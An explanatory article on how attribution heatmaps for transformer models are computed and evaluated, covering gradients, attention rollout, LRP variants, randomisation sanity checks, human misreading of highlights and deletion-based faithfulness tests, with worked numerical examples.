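# How to Evaluate Attribution Methods for Transformers Beyond Looking at Heatmaps

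## What is an attribution heatmap, and how is one computed for a transformer?

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. The parts are tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model and patches (small squares of the image) in a vision model. Researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, which colours the text or image most strongly where the scores are highest. If a model has classified a film review as negative, the heatmap might show the word "dull" in deep red and leave the rest of the sentence nearly white.

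*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gives two uses for attribution heatmaps: debugging a model and checking that it is fair and unbiased. Both uses require the heatmap to be correct. Dozens of attribution methods now exist (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and two methods applied to the same prediction often disagree about which inputs mattered. This is partly because of the methods and partly because of the transformer, the neural network architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, now used in almost all language models and many vision models.

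### A transformer in outline

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A vision transformer does the same with patches of an image. The ViT-base model that Chefer and colleagues studied uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The model also needs a positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence or image. Some models add it to the embeddings, and others apply it inside attention.

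The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the whole computation as a "residual stream", in which a block reads the vector at a position, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, the final vector at any position is the sum of the original embedding and all the updates the blocks have added there. Most current models also normalise each vector to a standard scale before every block.

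For the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It takes the dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key and divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in those vectors. The softmax function then turns the results for token *i* into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

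aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In a model that generates text, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In BERT, a widely used model for classifying text, a token also receives information from later tokens.

The model multiplies a final vector by an output matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A text generator has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a classifier has one for each class. BERT and ViT classifiers compute their logits from the final vector of a special classification token at the start of the input. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities. An attribution concerns a single logit or probability, written f(x), for one input x.

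### From scores to a picture

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per token or patch. In most methods, a positive score means that the token or patch raised the logit, and a negative score means that it lowered the logit. Turning the list into colours requires several more decisions, which can change what the viewer sees.

Gradient methods and relevance propagation, both explained below, produce a number for every entry of a token's embedding. The analyst's first and least visible decision is how to combine these numbers into one score. Suppose the numbers are 3, −3 and 1 for one token and 1, 1 and 0 for another. Summing gives 1 and 2, so the second token looks more important. The Euclidean norm gives about 4.4 and 1.4, which reverses the order. Summing only the positive numbers, as *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) does, gives 4 and 2.

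The choice has measurable effects. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, applied integrated gradients (described below) to a BERT model that classifies IMDB film reviews, then deleted the top-scoring words and recorded the average drop in the predicted probability. A larger drop is better. The drop was 0.214 with the norm and 0.179 with the mean over embedding entries. The plain gradient, a simpler method, scored between the two, at 0.192.

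A norm is never negative, so it also discards the sign, as does taking absolute values. A word that lowered the logit then gets the same colour as one that raised it. Normalisation hides the overall size of the scores. Ferrando and colleagues rescale the scores of each input to sum to one, and other software divides by the largest score. Either way, a prediction for which no word mattered much can produce as vivid a map as one that depended on a single word.

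For images, Chefer and colleagues drop the special tokens, arrange the remaining scores in the patch grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. For a 224 × 224 image with 196 patches, this turns 196 scores into 50,176 coloured pixels. The soft contours that seem to trace an object's edge between patch centres come from the interpolation. The heatmap doesn't show any score assigned to the classification token.

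### Leave-one-out and gradients

The most direct way to score a token is to take it away and run the model again. Leave-one-out (LOO) does exactly this:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as its reference because it depends only on the model's output for a given input, not on the network's internal arithmetic. However, leave-one-out requires a lot of computation, since a 500-token review needs 501 runs of the model. It can also miss redundant evidence. If either of two words in a review would be enough for the verdict, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. The score may also depend on whether one deletes the token or replaces it with something neutral.

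Gradients are far cheaper, since one forward and one backward pass score every token at once. The gradient of the logit with respect to a token's embedding, ∇ₓᵢ f(x), describes how the logit would respond to a tiny change in each entry of that embedding. Two scores are in common use:

gradient norm: ‖∇ₓᵢ f(x)‖

gradient × input: ∇ₓᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

The gradient's norm measures sensitivity, and its dot product with the embedding gives an estimate of contribution, which can be negative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, stress that a gradient explains the logit's slope rather than its value, so it picks out tokens for which a slight perturbation would change the output a lot. When the model is already so confident that more evidence makes no difference, the slope is close to zero even for the word that made it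 confident. In deep networks, gradients are also noisy and change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), are an answer to the flat slope. The method picks a baseline input x′ meant to carry no information, such as a black image or a zero embedding. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

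IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Even if the slope is flat at the end of the path, the method captures the output's rise earlier on. Software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 steps and a baseline made of mask tokens, which BERT uses in place of hidden words. A different baseline gives different scores, because completeness fixes only their total.

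### Attention rollout

Attention weights look like ready-made attributions, since they state how much each token draws on every other. The trouble is depth. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "dull" already holds a mixture of the whole sentence, so a large weight on that position says little about the word "dull". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer, mix in the identity matrix *I* to stand for the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

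Aˡ = 0.5 · Wˡ + 0.5 · I

rollout = Aᴸ · Aᴸ⁻¹ · … · A¹

Here Wˡ holds the averaged attention weights of layer *l*, and *L* is the number of layers. In a classifier, the scores come from the classification token's row of the product.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the last layer's raw attention and rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared both with a version of leave-one-out that replaces each word with an "unknown" token. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tuned for sentiment classification, they compared both with input gradients instead. Over 100 sentences, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout's improvement over raw attention was large in the first test and very small in the second, but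 the tests used different reference scores as well as different models.

Some of the weakness comes from the formula, which omits the values and the feed-forward blocks and fixes the residual share at one half regardless of what the model does. The formula also omits the target class, so rollout produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat" in a picture that contains both, as Chefer and colleagues observe. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through the attention weights, not of how the hidden vectors evolve.

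### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the logit backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. The share that a unit or input receives is its relevance, *R*. The governing principle is conservation, which means that relevance sums to the logit at every layer.

For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the usual formula is the ε-rule:

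Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. If the bias *b* contributes another 4, the inputs receive 3 and 1, and the bias receives the other 4. Arras and colleagues note that the input scores therefore add up exactly to the logit only when all biases are zero, and that programmers can use this to check their code.

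Two parts of a transformer, attention heads and layer normalisation, do not fit the rule, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies both as causes of unreliable explanations. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its spread. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a straightforward linear approximation of this division leaves about 99% of the relevance in a bias-like remainder. The accepted remedy is to treat the spread as a constant, which lets relevance pass through intact.

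Attribution methods handle attention in two main ways. The attention weights and the values both depend on the input, and the model multiplies them, so each method needs a rule for dividing the product's relevance between them.

CP-LRP, the method of *XAI for Transformers*, holds the attention weights fixed. The output Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ is then linear in the values, so the ε-rule applies and all the relevance flows through the values, with none through the queries and keys. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes implementing this by detaching the gradient through the attention pattern. The resulting scores reflect what each token contributed given its attention weights, but not what determined those weights.

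AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the weights in play. It splits the relevance of every product aⱼvⱼ equally, half to the value and half to the weight. It then carries the weights' half back through the softmax to the raw attention scores sⱼ, by the rule

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₖ R(aₖ))

and finally divides each result equally between the query and the key. The softmax step does not conserve relevance among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the ground that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each, which amounts to a built-in bias, and a bias may absorb relevance. Forcing conservation at this step has a price. On a question about a Wikipedia passage on Mount Everest, two older variants that do so produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵ in either direction and heatmaps resembling random noise, while those of CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4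 and 4.

Researchers dispute whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is more faithful. The label "LRP" also doesn't specify which rule is used for linear layers. In vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε-rule in many linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. That change alone raised CP-LRP's score on their patch-removal test from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, also with the γ-rule, scored 6.19.

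### One prediction, four sets of scores

A made-up model, small enough to work out by hand, shows how far these families can differ. It has a single attention head and no other layers. The classification token attends to three words, "The film shines", and the head's output is the logit for "positive review". The raw attention scores for the three words are ln 2, 0 and 0, so the softmax gives weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. Their values are 1, 2 and 8, so the logit is ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 8 = 3.

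| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| shines | 0.25 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

"The" has the highest attention weight. CP-LRP gives "shines" by far the largest share and "The" a small positive one. Leave-one-out gives "The" a strongly negative score because of the softmax. Removing "The" raises the attention weights of the other two words to ½ each, and the logit rises from 3 to 5. CP-LRP doesn't capture this effect because it holds the weights fixed. If the experimenter set a word's value to zero but kept the weights, leave-one-out would return exactly the CP-LRP column. A heatmap of absolute values would be even more misleading, since "The" would be the brightest word in the leave-one-out map despite its negative score.

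The CP-LRP scores sum to the logit, 3. The leave-one-out scores sum to −0.67, since their definition doesn't require them to sum to the logit. AttnLRP gives "The" a score between the other two because half the relevance goes through the attention weights, where the softmax rule assigns the word a negative amount. It also gives −0.17 to the classification token, whose query helped set those weights. The AttnLRP scores sum to 1.85 less than the logit because the softmax absorbs that much relevance.

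Attribution methods also disagree in this way on real models. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well its scores reflect what the model's output depends on, and on its plausibility, which is how well they match what a person would mark as important. Suppose a model has learned to classify film reviews using only the ratings in the text, such as "3/10". A faithful heatmap would highlight the digits. A person would underline words such as "dull" and "overlong", so a heatmap that highlighted those words would be plausible but unfaithful.

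Studies often report measures of both faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in order of their scores and measured the model's accuracy, which bears on faithfulness. They also compared their maps with the outlines of objects and with passages that people had marked in film reviews, which bears on plausibility. They acknowledge that it is unsettled whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few spots that decide the label. Achtibat and colleagues explicitly named the two properties as separate. For plausibility, they checked whether the top-scoring token fell within the answer marked in SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, and they acknowledge that a model may rely on more than the marked answer.

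Heatmaps can't be checked against the true attribution because no record of one exists. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every weight and intermediate value of a prediction, but none of these shows how to divide the output among the inputs. The division is obvious for a model that only adds up separate terms, one per input. When inputs multiply each other, as they do throughout attention, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the output.

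You et al. give the example f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which outputs 24. Setting any one input to zero brings the output to zero, so leave-one-out gives each input 24. LRP with the equal split gives 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two, although both networks compute the same function. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. With zero as the reference, it gives each input 8. All of these calculations are correct, and inspecting the network more closely would not single one out. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers.

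If a method ranks one word far above another, one can still change the words and see whether the output responds accordingly. But the user has no correct heatmap to guide even small decisions. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because someone has to choose its baseline, and in ordinary use there is no ground truth to tune that choice against.

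## Why can a heatmap that looks right be wrong?

There is no correct heatmap to check against, so people usually compare a heatmap with their own idea of what matters in the image or text. Much of the early work on attribution methods did the same. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that none of the popular gradient-based methods for images came with a quantitative evaluation. The 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, openly followed earlier work in judging heatmaps only by how they looked.

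A viewer sees the image and the prediction, but not the computation between them. Suppose a model labels a photo "ship" and the heatmap outlines the ship. The model may recognise hulls and funnels, or the attribution method may outline whatever object is in the picture, regardless of the model. Both would produce the same heatmap, so a viewer can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

A viewer can just as easily reject a correct heatmap because it looks wrong. A model may recognise ships by the water around them, just as the film-review model used only the ratings. A correct heatmap would then highlight scattered patches of water. The viewer may well prefer a heatmap that neatly outlines the ship, and so discard evidence that the model relies on the wrong cue.

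Changing the model while keeping the image the same can help separate the two explanations of the neat outline. If the heatmap depends on what the model has learned, it should change too.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and it became a standard check. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photos, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and ending at the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

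They measured similarity in four ways: the rank correlation of the signed scores; the rank correlation of their absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images; and the correlation of HOG features, which describe local edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with real heatmaps for 50 images. All four averages were within 0.005 of zero, so a value well above zero indicates real similarity.

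The gradient heatmaps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. The heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, changed too. But those from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, failed in the same way. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation heatmaps were almost indistinguishable from those for a network with entirely random weights.

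For integrated gradients and gradient × input, how much the heatmap changed under randomisation depended on the measure. A bird in the photo was still recognisable in the heatmap after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all remained high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input's shape survives even if the gradient is noise. If the input is a digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. The change was in the signs, which a heatmap of absolute values doesn't show.

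Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. A network can reach over 95% accuracy on such data by memorising it, but it does no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit's shape also remained clear with integrated gradients and gradient × input. An analyst could easily have mistaken these three methods' heatmaps for those of a working model.

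Some of the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer and traced part of the resemblance to its architecture. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. The pattern of activity is the same across uniform regions but different at edges, so edges show up in the heatmap even if the filter is random. They suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave similarly.

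### What does a failed check prove?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task could have produced the failures. A digit image contains only the digit, and ImageNet photos often have one centred object. Even a random network responds differently to the object than to the background, so its heatmap may highlight the same region as a trained network's, and both heatmaps may be correct.

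In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the experimenter tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compute the effect of training on the heatmap for each task separately and then average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the heatmap for image x, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained model. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only natural tasks in the sum, and Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones. One model was trained to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Others were given a digit with a rectangle or circle and trained to classify either the digit or the shape. A third task paired two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps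 for trained and random networks, and on the tasks with several objects it highlighted the object that determined the label.

So guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least for some tasks. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is example heatmaps judged by eye, and it doesn't help with an ordinary photo of one object, for which the trained and random networks still give nearly the same heatmap. They also conclude that if both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass the check on a well-chosen task, the check gives no reason to prefer either.

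In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse than those three in the randomisation check.

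One reason is that noise does well in the randomisation check. For a patch of two heatmaps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ stands for the means, σ² for the variances and σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If A and B are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. A method that draws random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

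Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network from the top should leave some of a faithful heatmap intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, their formula gives only about a 3% chance that random weights will give the weaker group the larger positive contribution to a unit. Skip connections also carry the signal around randomised layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with the original ones and the LRP heatmaps barely changed. Transformers have skip connections around every block, so the same should hold for them.

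These arguments are convincing against using the check to rank methods, but less so as a defence of guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps looked the same even when every weight was random. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change with the model, and recommend the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation changes the explanation at all. They also acknowledge that replacing parts of an image is an imperfect test, since the result depends on what replaces them.

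### The check on text models and vision transformers

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that randomising a model's weights affects integrated gradients differently on text and images. On Inception, the heatmaps kept the structure of the image, as in the original study, and leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM. On a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews, the heatmaps looked arbitrary as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer, with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero.

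They give two reasons. Embeddings lack the strong visual structure of a photo, and summing over the embedding entries to get one score per token lets positive and negative values cancel. The second reason depends on how the analyst combines the entries, since taking a norm avoids the cancellation. The study was small, with ten randomisations per layer and averages over ten sentences, but it shows that a method's failure on images doesn't automatically carry over to text.

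*Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the heatmaps of a trained vision transformer (ViT-B/16) with those of a randomised copy on 565 images. Some of the results are below. Values near zero mean that randomising the model changed the heatmap.

| Method | Rank correlation of absolute scores | Correlation of edge directions (HOG) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.027 | 0.234 |
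| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LIME | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |

LIME and KernelSHAP hide regions of the image in many combinations and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. The regions are groups of adjacent pixels that the software computes from the image alone, so their borders follow the edges of objects, which explains the very high HOG values. Even with a random model, a viewer would see familiar outlines, although the ranking of the regions has largely changed.

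The randomised copy wasn't fully random because it kept its trained query, key and value projections, normalisation layers and positional embeddings, which may explain some of the remaining similarity. The paper's own attribution method had the highest rank correlation on this model, 0.454. According to the paper, the gradient's sensitivity to the weights doesn't imply that it is faithful.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after full randomisation, one vision transformer's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that it failed the test. However, the top 10% of patches in the two heatmaps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which suggests that it passed. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth heatmaps without negative scores. For example,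 the four-patch heatmaps (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but different top-scoring patches.

Researchers also tend to conclude too much when a heatmap passes a randomisation test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) randomised the weights of a vision transformer that they had designed so that its output is a sum of patch contributions. The correlations with the original heatmap fell below 0.5 and then levelled off, which they took to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The model's design may well support that claim, but the correlations show only that the heatmap depends on the weights. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) is more careful and claims only that its heatmaps are sensitive to the weights, but its evidence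 is a figure in which the heatmaps visibly degrade.

Sarpong and Commey call the weight and label checks necessary but not sufficient. In an extreme case, a method could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the words by the numbers it produced. Its heatmaps would pass both checks because they would change completely whenever the weights changed, but they would contain no information about which words mattered.

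### How people read highlighted words

Even a faithful heatmap can mislead if people misread the colours. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) asked people how important single words in a highlighted sentence had been to a sentiment model. One hypothesis was that long words would seem more important because their coloured area is larger. Another was that people's own opinion of a word would affect their answers.

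Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, confirmed the effect of word length and then studied the effect of adjacent words. They showed 100 crowd workers highlighted sentences from Wikipedia and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was factual. Participants rated how important one word in each of 150 sentences was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The highlighting showed random scores in one experiment and SHAP values from a real language model in the other. The random scores had no connection to any model, so any systematic effect on the ratings beyond that of a word's own colour had to come from how people read the display.

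The colours of neighbouring words did affect how important a word seemed. In a phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase could make it seem less important by contrast. Left and right neighbours also had different effects, but not consistently. With random scores, a word seemed closer in importance to its left neighbour, while with SHAP values it seemed closer to its right neighbour.

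These distortions are modest. In the experiment with random scores, the test statistic for the word's own colour was 581, compared with at most 1.5 for any effect of a neighbouring word. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof of existence, limited to English, lay readers and one style of highlighting. Still, two methods could give "York" the same score and leave readers with different impressions of its importance, only because they scored "New" differently.

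### When heatmaps of one prediction disagree

Judging heatmaps by eye is riskier because attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues found such disagreement, and Chaszczewicz cites a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that also found little correlation between a range of methods. Neely and colleagues argue that agreement would be a poor test because it assumes that one of the methods is already nearly ideal.

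In a retinal scan example from *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow region low in the image, while two other methods gave more diffuse heatmaps for the same prediction. The prediction was wrong, and no one had marked the correct region. A viewer who chose the heatmap that made the most medical sense could be reassured about a wrong prediction.

A heatmap can highlight a sensible word that the model may not need for its answer. Chaszczewicz recounts an example from Jain and Wallace in which a model is given one sentence saying that John travelled to the garden and another saying that Sandra did, and is then asked where Sandra is. Its attention is on "garden" in Sandra's sentence, as one would hope. When Jain and Wallace moved the attention to "garden" in John's sentence, the output hardly changed. The example is weaker than it looks, because both positions contain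 the right answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input. They instead trained a whole model to produce misleading attention, and the model produced alternative weights that were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's were.

The same method can even rank tokens differently on nearly identical models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes ten variants of DistilBERT, made by adding slight noise to its attention weights as a stand-in for separate training runs. Each token's score was the average attention it received. Over ten sentences, the mean rank correlation between variants was 0.637. Of 59 pairs of adjacent tokens, 88% swapped rank order in more than a tenth of cases. The paper attributes this to adjacent words carrying overlapping information, as in "very good", where either word could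 get the credit. The experiment covers only attention scores and a few sentences, but it's a good reason not to read much into slight colour differences between neighbouring words.

### An example: heatmaps that cover more of the object

Bakish and colleagues make a kind of visual argument that is still common. Their method extends AttnLRP by also assigning relevance to the positional encodings. In the caption of their opening figure, they describe the positional heatmaps as "less fragmented" than AttnLRP's and say that they capture more of the object. They later compare examples from DeiT, a vision transformer. In pictures of a snake, a bird and a shark, the positional relevance spreads over the whole animal, whereas AttnLRP highlights a few patches. They suggest that positional relevance better captures structure and broad regions.

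That may be true, but the pictures can't establish it. If the model recognised the shark by its fin alone, the sparse heatmap would be the faithful one, and the extra coverage would be an error. Judging a heatmap by how well it covers the object applies the viewer's standard of plausibility. The randomisation experiments also showed that object shapes can appear in a heatmap even when the model has learned nothing. The extra coverage could also arise because the method sums only positive contributions, so negative ones can't cancel any of the colour.

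To test whether the extra patches matter, one could cover only those patches and see whether the prediction changes. One could also randomise the weights and see whether the heatmap still fills the shark. Bakish and colleagues also report removal tests, in which their method often does better. But when they removed the highest-ranked patches first, it did slightly worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons.

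### What looking is good for

Looking at heatmaps is still a quick way to find bugs. If the heatmap is the same for every input, or a programming error has shifted the patches by one column, a person will notice at once, while an average score over a thousand images may only look a little low.

Looking at heatmaps is also a good way to come up with hypotheses. If the colour is on the waves, the obvious next step is to crop out the water and run the model again. Bakish and colleagues propose that objects with a usual setting, such as boats on water or aeroplanes in the sky, should have a larger share of positional relevance, which an experiment could also test. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that their heatmaps seemed to stay on the object even when the model was wrong. They then checked how often this happened, and found that the heatmap's centre of mass was inside the object's bounding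 box in 93.4% of test images from a bird dataset. This supports the visual impression, though it doesn't show that the model used those regions.

The other difficulty with looking is the choice of examples, since almost any method produces a few attractive heatmaps. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) propose AggAtt, which shows a whole dataset at once. They build 2 × 2 grids from photos that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, and always explain the class of the top-left photo, so that the target is in the same place in every heatmap and averaging makes sense. They sort the heatmaps from best to worst by the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photo, then average them within six bins: the top 2%, the next 3%, two groups of 45% each, the next 3% and the bottom 2%. The narrow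 bins at the ends keep the best and worst cases visible. For individual examples, they show the median heatmap of a bin instead of choosing one.

Rao and colleagues found failures that a few well-chosen pictures could have hidden. In one test, they placed two photos of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners of an image, and altered the network so that only the top-left photo could affect the output. Grad-CAM's average heatmaps highlighted both corners. RISE, which scores pixels by covering the image with random masks, located the top-left photo well in about half of the images and gave noisy results for the rest.

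AggAtt still depends on the score used to sort the heatmaps. In an ordinary grid, where the whole image can affect the output, a heatmap in the worst bin may be correct, because the network may use a dog in one corner as evidence for a similar breed in another. Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. The grids would also work for vision transformers, but sentences have no fixed layout, so averaging their heatmaps word by word would be meaningless. For text, a researcher can instead sort the heatmaps by a score chosen in advance and publish the best, median and worst without averaging them.

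## How do removal tests measure faithfulness?

If a heatmap puts all its colour on a shark's fin, covering the fin should lower the model's confidence in "shark" more than covering an equally large patch of water. Removal tests extend this check to every score in a heatmap. They rely on a definition from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), in which tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially change what it generates. Anyone who accepts this definition can test a set of scores by running the model, without a correct heatmap for comparison.

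### The procedure

The basic test has six steps:

1. Choose an output to track, such as the probability of the predicted class, and record its value f₀ for the intact input.
2. Compute the attribution scores once and sort the tokens or patches from highest to lowest.
3. Split the sorted list into K groups of about equal size. A group may be a single token.
4. Replace the first group using a removal operator, such as a mask token or a blurred patch, then run the model again and record the output f₁.
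5. Replace the next group as well, without restoring the first, and continue until nothing is left. This gives f₂, …, f_K.
6. Summarise the values in one number, average it over many inputs, and compare it with the result for other methods and for a random order.

The test takes K + 1 runs of the model per input. Its result depends on which output it tracks. Many vision studies track accuracy over a whole dataset, which changes only when predicted labels change. If a two-class model's probability for the right label falls from 0.90 to 0.55, its accuracy stays the same.

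The metrics below all use hard removal, which replaces the chosen inputs completely. This can produce out-of-distribution inputs, a problem that soft removal is meant to reduce.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Plotting f₀ to f_K against the share of the input removed gives the deletion curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. With straight lines between the points, the area is

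deletion area = (1/K) · [(f₀ + f_K)/2 + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K₋₁]

Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability that "This long dull film" is a negative review. Ranking A orders the words "dull", "long", "This", "film". As the experimenter deletes them in that order, the probability falls to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Ranking B orders them "This", "dull", "long", "film", and deleting them in that order gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

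area A = ¼ · (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 0.35

area B = ¼ · (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.45 + 0.20) = 0.50

Ranking A scores better, and the whole difference comes from the first two deletions. After the third, both rankings have removed the same three words, so the curves meet at 0.20.

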